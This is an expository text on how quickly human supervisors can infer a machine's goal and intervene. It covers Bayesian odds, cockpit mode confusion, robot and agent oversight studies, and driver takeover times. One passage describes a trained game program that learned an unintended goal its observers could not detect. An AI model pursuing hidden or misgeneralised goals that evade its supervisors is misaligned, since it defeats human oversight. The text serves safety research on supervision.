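A supervisor usually receives evidence bit by bit, and Bayes' rule is then easier to apply in the form of odds. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that the machine has the wrong goal or the right one. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the goal were wrong, divided by how probable it would be if the goal were right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The time the supervisor needs is therefore the distance to cover divided by the speed:

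time = (log-odds required − log-odds at the start) ÷ average evidence per second

"Evidence" here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With logarithms to base 2, evidence that doubles the odds counts as one unit.

In an invented example, a supervisor gets a new glimpse of the machine every 0.2 seconds. What the supervisor sees each time is twice as likely if the machine has the wrong goal as if it has the right one, so each glimpse doubles the odds that the goal is wrong. To be 95% certain of that, the supervisor needs odds of 19 to 1. Starting from even odds, this takes five glimpses, or one second, because four would only bring the odds to 16 to 1. If only 1% of machines in this situation have the wrong goal, the supervisor starts from odds of 1 to 99 and needs eleven glimpses, or 2.2 seconds.

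| Chance of a wrong goal beforehand | Doublings needed | Glimpses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.2 | 5 | 1.0 s |
| 1 in 100 | 10.9 | 11 | 2.2 s |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.5 | 18 | 3.6 s |

The supervisor who takes 3.6 seconds does so because they have to overcome a well-founded belief that the machine is working properly, not because they are inattentive or complacent. They see the same glimpses as the others and draw the correct conclusion from each. If they ignored the machine's record and started from even odds of a fault, they would be ready to act after five glimpses. But with a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be a real fault only about once in every 300 times they saw five such glimpses.

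A well-calibrated supervisor, whose certainty matches how often they are right, therefore takes longer to recognise a rare fault when the machine is more reliable. In this example, every tenfold improvement in reliability adds about two-thirds of a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 18 metres. The more reliable machine is still safer overall because it goes wrong much less often. But the supervisor is less likely to catch each fault that occurs, so a safety calculation that assumes the same success rate at every level of reliability will overestimate safety.

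The supervisor's task is easier in this example because every glimpse points to the right conclusion. If suspicious glimpses instead occur two-thirds of the time when the goal is wrong and one-third of the time when it is right, each one still doubles the odds that the goal is wrong, but each ordinary glimpse halves them. When the goal is wrong, three glimpses on average include two doublings and one halving, a net gain of one doubling. The supervisor therefore needs three times as long, an average of 3.0, 6.6 and 10.8 seconds. Successive glimpses may also repeat the same information. After seeing the drone heading for the trees, the supervisor learns little from seeing it still heading there a fifth of a second later, and anyone who counts both glimpses in full will become certain too soon.

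The required certainty is also a choice, and it could be far below 95% where stopping the machine causes little disruption. People can apply a threshold only if they know how certain they are, and they differ widely in this. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025), 100 people drove pairs of simulated robots through a doorway and said which robot had the shorter control delay. They had to infer the delay from how the robots responded, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

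The researchers scored each person by the chance that they would give a higher confidence rating to a correct answer than to a wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence does not predict correctness. The average was 0.65, and individuals ranged from 0.45 to 0.85. The delays differed by at most a tenth of a second, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep people at about 70% correct, so scores might be higher in clearer cases. Even so, an instruction to intervene "when you are confident" would have worked well for some of these people and hardly at all for others.

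### Hidden modes in the cockpit

In the maze experiments, people could see everything that bore on the dot's goal, but in an aircraft much of that information is inside a computer. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), the aviation researcher Earl Wiener reported on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. A glass cockpit has electronic screens in place of most of the dials.

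Sarter and Woods (1993) report in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that about 55% of pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, although pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft. They also quote Earl Wiener's summary of the questions pilots in such cockpits most often ask: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The first question is about the machine's current goal, and the third is about its next action. Pilots usually ask the second when the machine has done something that does not fit the goal they had in mind.

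Mode confusion occurs when someone is wrong about which mode a system is in or what that mode does, and automation surprise occurs when the system then behaves in a way they did not expect. The NASA paper *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces such problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what comes next. Mode problems had contributed to four airline accidents in highly automated aircraft shortly before the paper was published.

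Sarter and Woods asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to describe times when the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route, had surprised them. Of the 135 pilots who replied, 28 described mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that was too high to hold the airspeed. The system then switched to another mode to protect the speed, and the rate could change dramatically. The pilot had been right about the system's goal until the switch. The people in the maze experiments seemed to assume that goals mostly persist, and anyone who assumes this of an autopilot will be slow to notice when its goal changes.

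In another case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. When the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which triggered an alert at air traffic control. The computer was still using the cruise altitude that the pilots had entered and forgotten, but nothing in its behaviour showed this until the descent failed to begin.

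People are poor at noticing when something fails to happen. Sarter and Woods also had 20 pilots fly a simulator for an hour, and during the final approach they cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope markings then vanished from the main display. The researchers did not time the pilots' reactions precisely, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. In terms of the formula, the missing markings were strong evidence, but those pilots took in almost none of it during that time.

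A supervisor who knows which mode a machine is in can still misread its actions if they have the wrong idea of what that mode does. Before take-off, Sarter and Woods asked the same pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which below 64 knots would have pushed the levers forward again after the pilot had pulled them back. These pilots knew that the aircraft was taking off under automatic thrust, but they lacked a correct P(actions | goal) for that mode, so the levers' movement would probably have baffled them.

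Sarter and Woods blame weak feedback from the displays and gaps in pilots' understanding of how the modes interact. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they add that flexibility has a drawback, since every extra mode is one more thing for the supervisor to know about and keep track of. Their evidence comes from a single aircraft type around 1990. Only 135 of the 887 pilots surveyed responded, and pilots with a memorable incident to report may have been more likely to do so. The evidence shows what kinds of confusion occur but does not establish how often they occur on an ordinary flight.

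### Goals that look alike and goals nobody wrote down

A better mode display would not solve every problem, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many goals fit any sequence of actions. Their observers could infer the dot's goal because they had only three to consider, but they could not tell A from B while the dot was on a path that suited both. In one of Ullman and colleagues' clips, the large figure wandered over both the flower and the tree before it moved to block the small figure. Until that move, a figure that meant to hinder looked much like one that wanted the flower.

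When two goals make the same actions equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The formula's denominator is then zero, and the supervisor cannot tell the goals apart however long they watch. They must rely on the prior or get information elsewhere, for instance by looking up the target in the drone's orders.

Supervisors also tend to assume that the machine perceives what they would perceive in its place. The maze models rest on the same assumption, since Baker and colleagues gave their agents full knowledge of the maze, and Ullman and colleagues told participants that the figures knew where everything was. Suppose an automated car keeps its speed in daylight as it approaches a ladder lying in the road. If a human were driving, a passenger could reasonably infer that the driver had seen the ladder and meant to steer round it. The automated car may not have detected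 the ladder, so the same inference could be wrong. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke (2021) named the difficulty of working out what a robot knows about its surroundings the "perceptual belief problem".

A system that learns from experience may have a goal that no supervisor has considered. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to reach it. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as before. Anyone who had watched the training would have been very confident that the program was after the coin, and watching thousands more runs with the coin in the same place would have made them more confident.

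An observer who never thought of the goal "go to the right-hand end" could not have inferred it, because under Bayes' rule a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The best defence is to reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of" and to watch the machine in situations where the goals one has thought of would lead to different actions. It also makes sense to draw weaker conclusions about an unfamiliar system. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go, and they gave the movements less weight, although this may have been because the task was harder. A supervisor who is more cautious in this way gets less evidence from each second of watching, and so takes longer to infer the goal.

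### Does it help to treat a machine as an agent?

All of this reasoning treats the machine as an agent that pursues goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this as a practical method, though some engineers regard it as a mistake. *Shift and Blend* (Rozendaal, van Beek et al., 2020) summarises his distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance explains it by the laws of nature, and the design stance by what the thing was built to do. The intentional stance assumes that the thing has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. A passenger who says that the car left the motorway because it "wants to avoid a traffic jam" is taking the intentional stance. Engineers could explain the same exit through traffic data and route calculations, but the passenger's explanation is much shorter and predicts the next turn about as well.

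People readily attribute goals to things that move. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that viewers see goals in the movements of plain geometric shapes, and Baker and colleagues cite later work in which people kept doing so after researchers told them not to. With robots, the tendency seems to be weaker when people have time to reflect. Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) showed people short photo sequences of a humanoid robot and asked them to set a slider between a mechanical explanation and one that mentioned beliefs or wishes. On average, answers leaned somewhat toward the mechanical explanation, though people preferred the mental one for some scenes. A supervisor with two seconds to decide may reason differently from the people in this study.

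Rozendaal and colleagues built a backpack that could seem to have intentions, though it had only two distance sensors, a light sensor and a motor. The motor shifted it across the wearer's back, away from obstacles and towards light, so an onlooker could describe it as afraid of obstacles and in love with light. Sixteen students tried it on. In the later sessions they wore blindfolds and used it to find their way while the sound of fireworks suggested a party. In the last session the fireworks and the light were in different places. A student who thought the backpack loved light would have predicted its pull correctly, but one who thought it wanted to go to the party would have been wrong, because it could not detect sound. The researchers interviewed the students about their experiences but did not measure how well they predicted the backpack's movements, so the study cannot show which way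 of thinking works better.

The intentional stance should help as long as the machine is good at pursuing its goal and the supervisor knows roughly what it can perceive. It is most likely to mislead when something has broken, because a fault departs from the rational behaviour the stance assumes. A supervisor who is used to the drone having good reasons will tend to invent one when its navigation fails, perhaps that it has spotted something in the trees. The list of explanations should therefore always include "it is broken" and "it hasn't seen that".

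Supervisors also need the design stance to predict behavior that depends on an exact threshold. When the autopilot on the 737 stops holding the selected rate of climb, "it wants to protect the airspeed" is a good explanation of why. But to predict when this will happen, the pilot has to know how far the speed can stray from its target before the mode changes.

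## How long the inference takes

Inference time runs from the first evidence of a machine's goal to the moment the supervisor correctly identifies that goal. Hardly any experiments measure exactly this interval. Researchers can easily record when a video starts or a robot begins to move, but they have much more difficulty determining when the first useful evidence appeared. Published times range from half a second to more than four minutes, and much of that spread comes from differences in when researchers start and stop timing.

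### Stopping a video when the goal becomes clear

Some of the most systematic timings come from people watching other people. *Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?* (Malle and Holbrook, 2012) reports five experiments on how quickly observers make sense of everyday behaviour. In the fifth, 67 students watched short videos, such as one of someone welcoming a guest at the door. Before each video, a word on the screen told them to look for a sign that the person was acting intentionally, the person's goal, something the person was thinking or aware of, or a personality trait. As soon as they found it, they pressed the space bar to stop the video and said aloud what it was.

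On average, viewers stopped the video after 3,528 ms for intentionality, 3,603 ms for a goal, 3,918 ms for a belief and 4,600 ms for a personality trait. The times for intentionality and goals are too close to count as different.

Viewers probably spent much of this time waiting for the action to reveal its goal. The videos lasted between 4 and 12 seconds, and nobody can tell that a man is about to water a plant while he is still crossing the room. Viewers typically pressed the bar about halfway through. A third of the videos showed actions the researchers chose because people tend to agree about their goals. Viewers took 3.76 seconds to find the goal in these videos, compared with 3.08 seconds for ordinary actions, but they should have been quicker if the time was mostly spent thinking. Malle and Holbrook suggest that behaviour designed to bring out a particular inference may need a longer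 set-up, which delays the moment when the goal becomes clear.

The averages also leave out the roughly one quarter of videos that played to the end because the viewer never pressed the bar. When viewers pressed it, the researchers mainly checked that the answer was the right kind of thing, such as a goal when the word on the screen was the prompt for a goal. The 3.6 seconds is therefore the time people took to reach an answer, whether or not it was correct.

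The order of the inferences may be more useful to a designer than their duration. Viewers inferred goals about 0.3 seconds sooner than beliefs. A machine's nearest equivalent to a belief is what it has detected, such as the ladder in the road. A supervisor may therefore take longer to work out what a machine has detected than where it is going, although the viewers in this experiment were not watching machines.

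### Answering a question about behaviour already seen

In Studies 1 to 4, timing started only after the behaviour had ended. People read a one-sentence description for five seconds or watched a whole video, then saw a question such as "GOAL?" and pressed a key for yes or no. If they said yes to a question about a goal, they had to name the goal. The table shows how many milliseconds they took to press "yes".

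| Question about | Study 1 (text) | Study 2 (text) | Study 3 (video) | Study 4 (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 1,573 | 1,535 | 1,332 | 1,436 |
| Goal | 1,640 | 1,590 | 1,304 | 1,471 |
| Belief | 1,702 | 1,754 | 1,418 | 1,695 |
| Personality | 1,797 | 1,820 | 1,525 | 1,721 |
| Gender | 1,585 | 1,667 | 1,267 | 1,223 |

People took about a second and a half to report a goal, but most of that time must have gone on reading the question, remembering the scene and pressing the key rather than on inferring the goal. The sentences in the text studies often stated the person's gender outright, and people took about as long to report that as to report a goal. Malle and Holbrook conclude that people had usually worked out the goal while still watching or reading, though they could not rule out that some did so only after seeing the question.

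In the video studies, people identified gender faster than goals, by 37 ms in Study 3 and 248 ms in Study 4. Part of the larger gap came from a change of wording in Study 4, where "WANTED?" replaced the earlier question about a goal. The researchers estimate that this change alone slowed people by 133 ms. Students who took part later in the academic term were also about 80 ms slower.

These results imply that a supervisor will probably need a second or more to read and answer an approval prompt such as "Is the drone following the approved tank?", even if they already know the answer.

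### Identifying which target a controller is following

*Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) comes closest to testing a supervisor directly. An operator used a sliding joystick to keep a red cursor on a moving target. On a second screen, a participant acting as supervisor saw the same cursor and three moving targets, coloured green, yellow and pink. The operator's target followed the path of one of these three and occasionally switched to another. The supervisor had to press a key as fast as possible to show which one the operator was tracking.

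Ten people did this for 90 seconds in each of three conditions. In one, they had only the screen. In another, they could also see a second joystick, linked by a bar to the operator's so that the two moved together. In the third, they rested a hand on that joystick and let it move their hand, so they could feel the operator's command but not change it.

The command is useful because the joystick set the cursor's speed, so it moved before the cursor had travelled far. Gilbert and colleagues describe the benefit with a simple observer model, a formula for estimating something hidden from signals one can observe. It assumes that the operator pushes the joystick in proportion to the gap between target and cursor:

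command = gain × (target − cursor)

The gain is how strongly the operator responds to a gap of a given size. Anyone who knows the command and the gain can rearrange this to find the target:

estimated target = cursor + command ÷ gain

Suppose the cursor is at the 10 cm mark, the joystick is commanding 8 cm per second to the right, and the gain is 4 per second. The operator must be responding to a 2 cm gap between the cursor and the target, so the target is at 12 cm. A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to assume that the operator is tracking well and that the target is near 10 cm. If the yellow target is at 10 cm and the pink one is at 12 cm, that supervisor will wrongly choose yellow.

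In a simulation with a controller that reacted 0.14 seconds late, adding the command reduced the error in the estimated target position by about 30%. The experiment gave these averages:

| | Screen only | Saw the joystick | Felt the joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in identifying the target | 0.61 s | 0.56 s | 0.49 s |
| Share of time on the correct target | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Operator's tracking error | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.45 |

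Feeling the joystick cut the average delay by about a tenth of a second, but with ten participants, the differences in delay may be due to chance. Gilbert and colleagues report only one statistically significant difference, which is in accuracy between seeing the joystick and feeling it.

The model describes the information in the command, but people may not be able to use all of it. Watching the joystick gave participants the same information as holding it, yet they were slightly less accurate when watching it than with the screen alone. They said they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that touch worked better because everyone had practised as the operator and so knew how it felt to chase a target with that joystick.

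A human operator played the part of the automation and tracked better in some conditions than in others. The linked joysticks were heavier to move, and the supervisor's resting hand added resistance. Tracking was worst when supervisors could see the joystick but not touch it, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy between seeing the joystick and feeling it. Tracking was also worse when supervisors held the joystick than when they had only the screen, so the experiment may understate the benefit of touch over the screen alone. The researchers planned to replace the operator with a motor.

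Even the half-second delay includes some time when no supervisor could have identified the target, as well as the operator's response time. The target switched paths only when two of the three paths were passing each other at nearly the same speed, so the cursor's position fitted both equally well until they separated. Software calculated the delay by shifting the record of key presses along the record of true targets until the two matched best. The result is therefore one overall lag for the trial, not an average of separate reactions.

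In other respects, the task was easier than most supervision. The supervisor had only three possible goals to consider, all visible, and nothing else to do. Changes were also frequent, with four in less than nine seconds in one published stretch. People who expect a change need less evidence to accept that one has happened, as the odds formula implies. A drone supervisor who sees one wrong target a year may therefore need more than half a second to recognise it.

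### Timings with robots and vehicles

In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) had 33 people ask a robot to put an object on a plate, and told them to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The researchers made the robot misunderstand some requests, for example by picking up a bottle when someone had asked for a can. When the robot was going for the wrong object, people stopped it after an average of 5.52 seconds. The average fell to 4.66 seconds when the robot's screen-based eyes also showed a reflection of whatever it was looking at, although nobody had told participants what the eyes were for. Both averages include the time spent waiting for the robot to reveal its choice and the time taken to say "stop".

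Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured much longer times in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people watched a robot arm carry coloured shapes to matching holes and pushed it onto a better course when they thought it needed correcting. The robot headed for the right hole in 75% of trials for some participants and in 25% for others. When the robot took a direct path, or one exaggerated to reveal its goal, the first push came on average 13.5 to 14.8 seconds after it started moving. By then the more accurate robot had about 15% of its path left, and the less accurate one had less than 5%.

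People corrected the better robot about a second earlier, although the odds formula predicts that a more reliable machine's faults take longer to recognise. Both could be true, because the measured time ended when people pushed, and they may have identified the goal well before that. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt, which in the formula's terms means requiring less certainty before correcting the better robot. The errors fit this explanation. People missed 3% of the necessary corrections with the better robot and 11% with the worse one. In trials that would have succeeded without correction, they made unnecessary corrections 10% of the time with the better robot and 2% with the worse one.

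If people had pushed the arm as soon as they knew where it was going, they should also have corrected it earlier when its path was exaggerated, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that they did. With only ten people in each condition, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Even the better robot was heading for failure in a quarter of its trials, so the results are weak evidence about faults that occur once in 10,000.

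Distraction should lengthen all of these times. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, model a pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway and has to work out which side it will pass on. The model gives the robot's movement so far a cost under each possible intention, with a lower cost meaning a better fit. For two sides, their equation reduces to:

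log-odds of left = (cost if right − cost if left) ÷ λ

Here λ (lambda) stands for inattention. Doubling it halves the log-odds that the pedestrian gets from the same movement. If the difference in cost grows steadily as the robot approaches, a pedestrian with twice the λ takes twice as long to become equally certain. The model assumes this relationship, and nobody has measured λ in a supervisor.

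Goyal and colleagues also ran two hallway experiments with 45 people each and recorded how early each person committed to one side. This measure doesn't require a key press, but a cautious person might understand the robot and still delay committing. Researchers can also avoid a key press by asking people afterwards. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) had 32 pedestrians in virtual reality rate, from 0 to 10, how early they had recognised what an automated vehicle intended to do. Designers can use such ratings to compare displays but can't convert them into seconds.

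### Checking software after it has finished

Supervisors of software agents often review a record of finished work, so they don't have to wait for a movement to unfold. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. When they recognised that an answer was wrong, they took an average of 271 seconds with the standard record of the agent's steps and 230 seconds with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With so few participants, the true difference could be zero.

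People who wrongly accepted an incorrect answer spent nearly as long on it, at 252 and 234 seconds. A timer turned red after five minutes, which probably cut short some of the longer checks. Participants could use a browser, and many spent some of the four minutes repeating the agent's task themselves.

More time would not necessarily have helped those who missed the error, because they could have spent it repeating a test that could not detect it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but when a defect caused no visible failure, they did not gather the evidence that would have exposed it.

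### Comparing these times with knowledge of one's own intentions

The table compares these times with how long before a movement people reported intending to make it, in Libet's clock experiment and the later meta-analysis.

| What the person knows or infers | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own intention to move (Libet and colleagues; Braun and colleagues) | When they report first being aware of it | Their own movement or muscle activity begins | 0.12–0.20 s |
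| Another person's goal, while watching (Malle and Holbrook, Study 5) | Video begins | Viewer stops the video | 3.6 s |
| Another person's goal, after watching or reading (Malle and Holbrook, Studies 1–4) | Question appears | Viewer presses a key | 1.3–1.6 s |
| Which target a controller is tracking (Gilbert and colleagues) | Target switches paths | Supervisor presses the matching key | 0.49–0.61 s |
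| That a robot is going for the wrong object (Krüger and colleagues) | Robot's action begins | Person says "stop" | 4.7–5.5 s |
| That a robot arm needs correcting (Wang and colleagues) | Arm begins to move | Person first pushes it | 13.5–14.8 s |
| That a software agent's answer is wrong (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Finished task appears | Person submits a verdict | 230–271 s |

The 3.6 seconds and the 0.2 seconds measure different things, so their ratio of 18 is meaningless as a comparison of how long people take to recognise someone else's goal and their own. The 0.2 seconds is how long before moving people say they knew they would move, and nobody in Libet's experiment had to identify anything. The 3.6 seconds is how long viewers watched before they understood the goal, which depends partly on where the videos start. If the researchers had trimmed two seconds of irrelevant walking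 from the start of every video, the ratio would have fallen to about 8, although viewers would have been no better at inferring goals. Using another row of the table would change the ratio without fixing this problem, since none of the times for other agents is measured from the first useful evidence.

People normally know what they intend before they act, but a supervisor often has no evidence of a machine's intent until the machine starts to act. In Gilbert and colleagues' experiment, the operator was already following the new path while the supervisor was still working out which one it was.

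A machine can also signal its intention before it moves. In *Mirror Skin*, Wagmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality to simulate a robot whose surface showed an image of the part of a person's body it was about to touch. The 12 participants understood the intended touch faster and more accurately from this image than from the robot's gestures and gaze, including before the robot began to move. Such a signal gives a supervisor advance knowledge only if it comes early enough to be understood before the movement starts. If a supervisor needs 0.5 seconds to understand the signal and it appears 0.3 seconds before the robot moves, the supervisor will understand it 0.2 seconds after the movement has started.

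## From noticing to taking control

A supervisor who has worked out that a drone is chasing the wrong vehicle still has to decide whether to call it off or redirect it, then find and press the right button. The command then has to reach the drone, and the drone has to turn away. Intervention time runs from the first sign that something is wrong to the moment the supervisor's action takes effect. Most measurements of it come from driving, where researchers have asked thousands of people to take over from an automated car and timed their responses.

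### The stages of an intervention

An intervention has five stages. The supervisor notices that something has changed, infers what the machine is doing, decides what to do, and acts. The machine then needs time to respond.

Suppose an automated car starts to follow the wrong lane marking while the driver's hands are in their lap. The timings below are invented and split the driver's action into two movements.

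| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the drift | 1.0 s |
| Inferring that the car is following the wrong line | 0.8 s |
| Deciding to steer rather than brake | 0.4 s |
| Reaching for the wheel | 0.9 s |
| Turning the wheel | 0.3 s |
| Car moving back towards its lane | 0.8 s |

If each step had to wait for the one before, the intervention would take 4.2 seconds. But the driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what has gone wrong, so only the slower of these two activities counts:

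intervention time = noticing + the longer of (inferring + deciding) and (reaching) + turning + the car's response

This comes to 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 3.3 seconds. A driver who already had both hands on the wheel would be no quicker, because reaching takes less time than inferring and deciding. A driver who needed 2.5 seconds to put down a phone and reach for the wheel would take 4.6 seconds, and a clearer display would not help them.

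Either inferring what the system intends or reaching for the controls can be the slower step. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand a take-over request. Without a request telling them they were needed, drivers would have to infer it, and that could easily take longer than reaching for the controls.

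Before steering to correct a problem, a driver has to notice it and work out which way to steer. But where stopping is safe, a supervisor can decide on the response in advance. With a rule such as "brake whenever the car leaves its lane", the supervisor still has to notice the departure but has little left to infer or decide.

The machine normally responds only after the supervisor acts, and its response takes time. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 100 km/h needs about 3.5 seconds and 48 metres to stop, however quickly its driver reacted. A machine that can detect its own limits can start before the supervisor acts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes cars that begin to slow down as they alert the driver to take over, so some of the slowing happens while the driver is still noticing the problem and deciding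 what to do.

Published timings do not always separate these stages. Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, deliberately degraded a ship's sensors during trials that ended with mooring. In the event logs, detection averaged 3.17 seconds and controlled recovery averaged 6.34 seconds. Those two averages alone do not show how much of the time the operator took, so a designer cannot use them to decide whether to improve the software or the display.

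### How long drivers take to respond

Takeover time usually means the time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It leaves out the car's response and everything the driver does after that first input.

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could have reacted. The researchers compared conditions within the same study to find out what slows people down.

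| Condition | Average increase in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Request shown only visually, rather than by sound | 1.41 s* |
| Longer time budget, rather than a shorter one | 1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert | 1.19 s* |
| First takeover, rather than the second | 1.00 s |
| No request at all | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic present | 0.49 s* |
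| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

These increases cannot simply be added together. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for several factors at once in a statistical model, a handheld device added only about 0.6 seconds to a typical urgent takeover of 2.15 seconds. They found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by taking over sooner than they need to.

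Drivers took longer to take control when they had more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly drivers can respond from how quickly they want to. A driver with 15 seconds may sensibly check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. A long takeover time is therefore not always bad, and a short one may come with dangerously hard braking.

Averages can also make takeovers look safer than they are. If a driver never responded, the studies had no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accidents depend on the slowest responses, and they warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

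More recent work has not produced a single figure either. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles published up to 2025, cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers. Average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the mostly simulated studies. The drivers were presumably testers who expected faults, so ordinary owners may take longer.

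Liang and colleagues also list a 2024 experiment by Wu and co-authors with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, so drivers took no longer with 15 seconds than with 11. Even so, Wu and co-authors recommended the 15-second budget. Across ten such studies, the recommended budget left an average of six seconds after the driver's first input. Researchers evidently think that drivers still have a lot to do at that point. But drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

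### Holding the wheel, understanding the traffic and steering steadily

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they know how to respond. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly varied between situations, possibly because this movement is close to a reflex. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore reveals little about whether the driver has understood the situation.

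In simulator research for German insurers, Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues (2016) found that 90% of heavily distracted drivers had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within six to seven seconds. The same share had looked at the mirror and the speed display within 12 to 15 seconds. The averages in the previous section are lower partly because at least half of drivers are usually faster than the average, whereas these figures include most of the slow ones.

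Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017) tested understanding more directly. They showed 34 people clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and say how fast each was going relative to their own. Placement stopped improving much after 7 to 12 seconds, but judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver with ten seconds to take control might therefore know that there is a car in the next lane without knowing how quickly it is catching up.

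Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that steering may take much longer to stabilise than to begin. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their lane position. These figures come from different experiments, so subtracting one from another would be unreliable, but they all suggest that a driver's first input is a poor sign that the takeover is complete.

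### When the car gives no warning

A takeover request tells the driver to intervene. In a silent failure, the automation stops working properly without issuing an alert, so the driver has to notice unaided that the car is following the wrong path. This also happened in real-vehicle tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), where some systems switched off suddenly in tight bends and some gave no effective warning because they failed to detect irregular stationary obstacles. According to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the law assumes that the driver will recognise a malfunction immediately. That assumption can be optimistic when the failure is silent.

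*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in three track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car that followed another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automated car did not react, so the driver had to brake or steer. The researchers had explained the system's limits to drivers and, if drivers looked away, reminded them to pay attention.

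*How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) reports results for 76 drivers, of whom 21 (28%) crashed. Those who crashed had been looking at the obstacle and had noticed it, but apparently expected the car to deal with it. They may have made the same mistake as the passenger who assumes that an automated car has seen a ladder in the road. In terms of the five stages, they failed at the inferring stage, and better eye tracking would not have identified the problem.

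Drivers did much better when they were warned. In later track experiments, a hidden person drove the car to imitate automation, and participants received a takeover request before the same kind of event. All of them responded and none crashed. The request removed the need to work out whether the car would cope, but it was not the only difference, because these participants had used a system that did not need constant supervision.

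Drivers can handle a takeover badly even when they are alerted to it. Road Safety at Work's *How ready are you when vehicle safety technology fails?* (2019) describes a study in which drivers received a sound and a visual cue when the technology disengaged. Only half reported seeing the visual cue, and almost 70% drifted out of their lane. Many later remembered performing better than they had, so designers shouldn't rely on drivers' own accounts of how a takeover went.

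Drivers do much better with silent failures when they expect them. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, put 30 people in a moving simulator and switched off the automation 12 times for each driver. The only cues were a slight turn of the steering wheel, the car's movement and a change on the dashboard. The drivers eventually took over every time, but the car strayed into another lane in 50 of the 356 valid cases, or 14%, and 35 of those happened while drivers were doing a task on a touchscreen.

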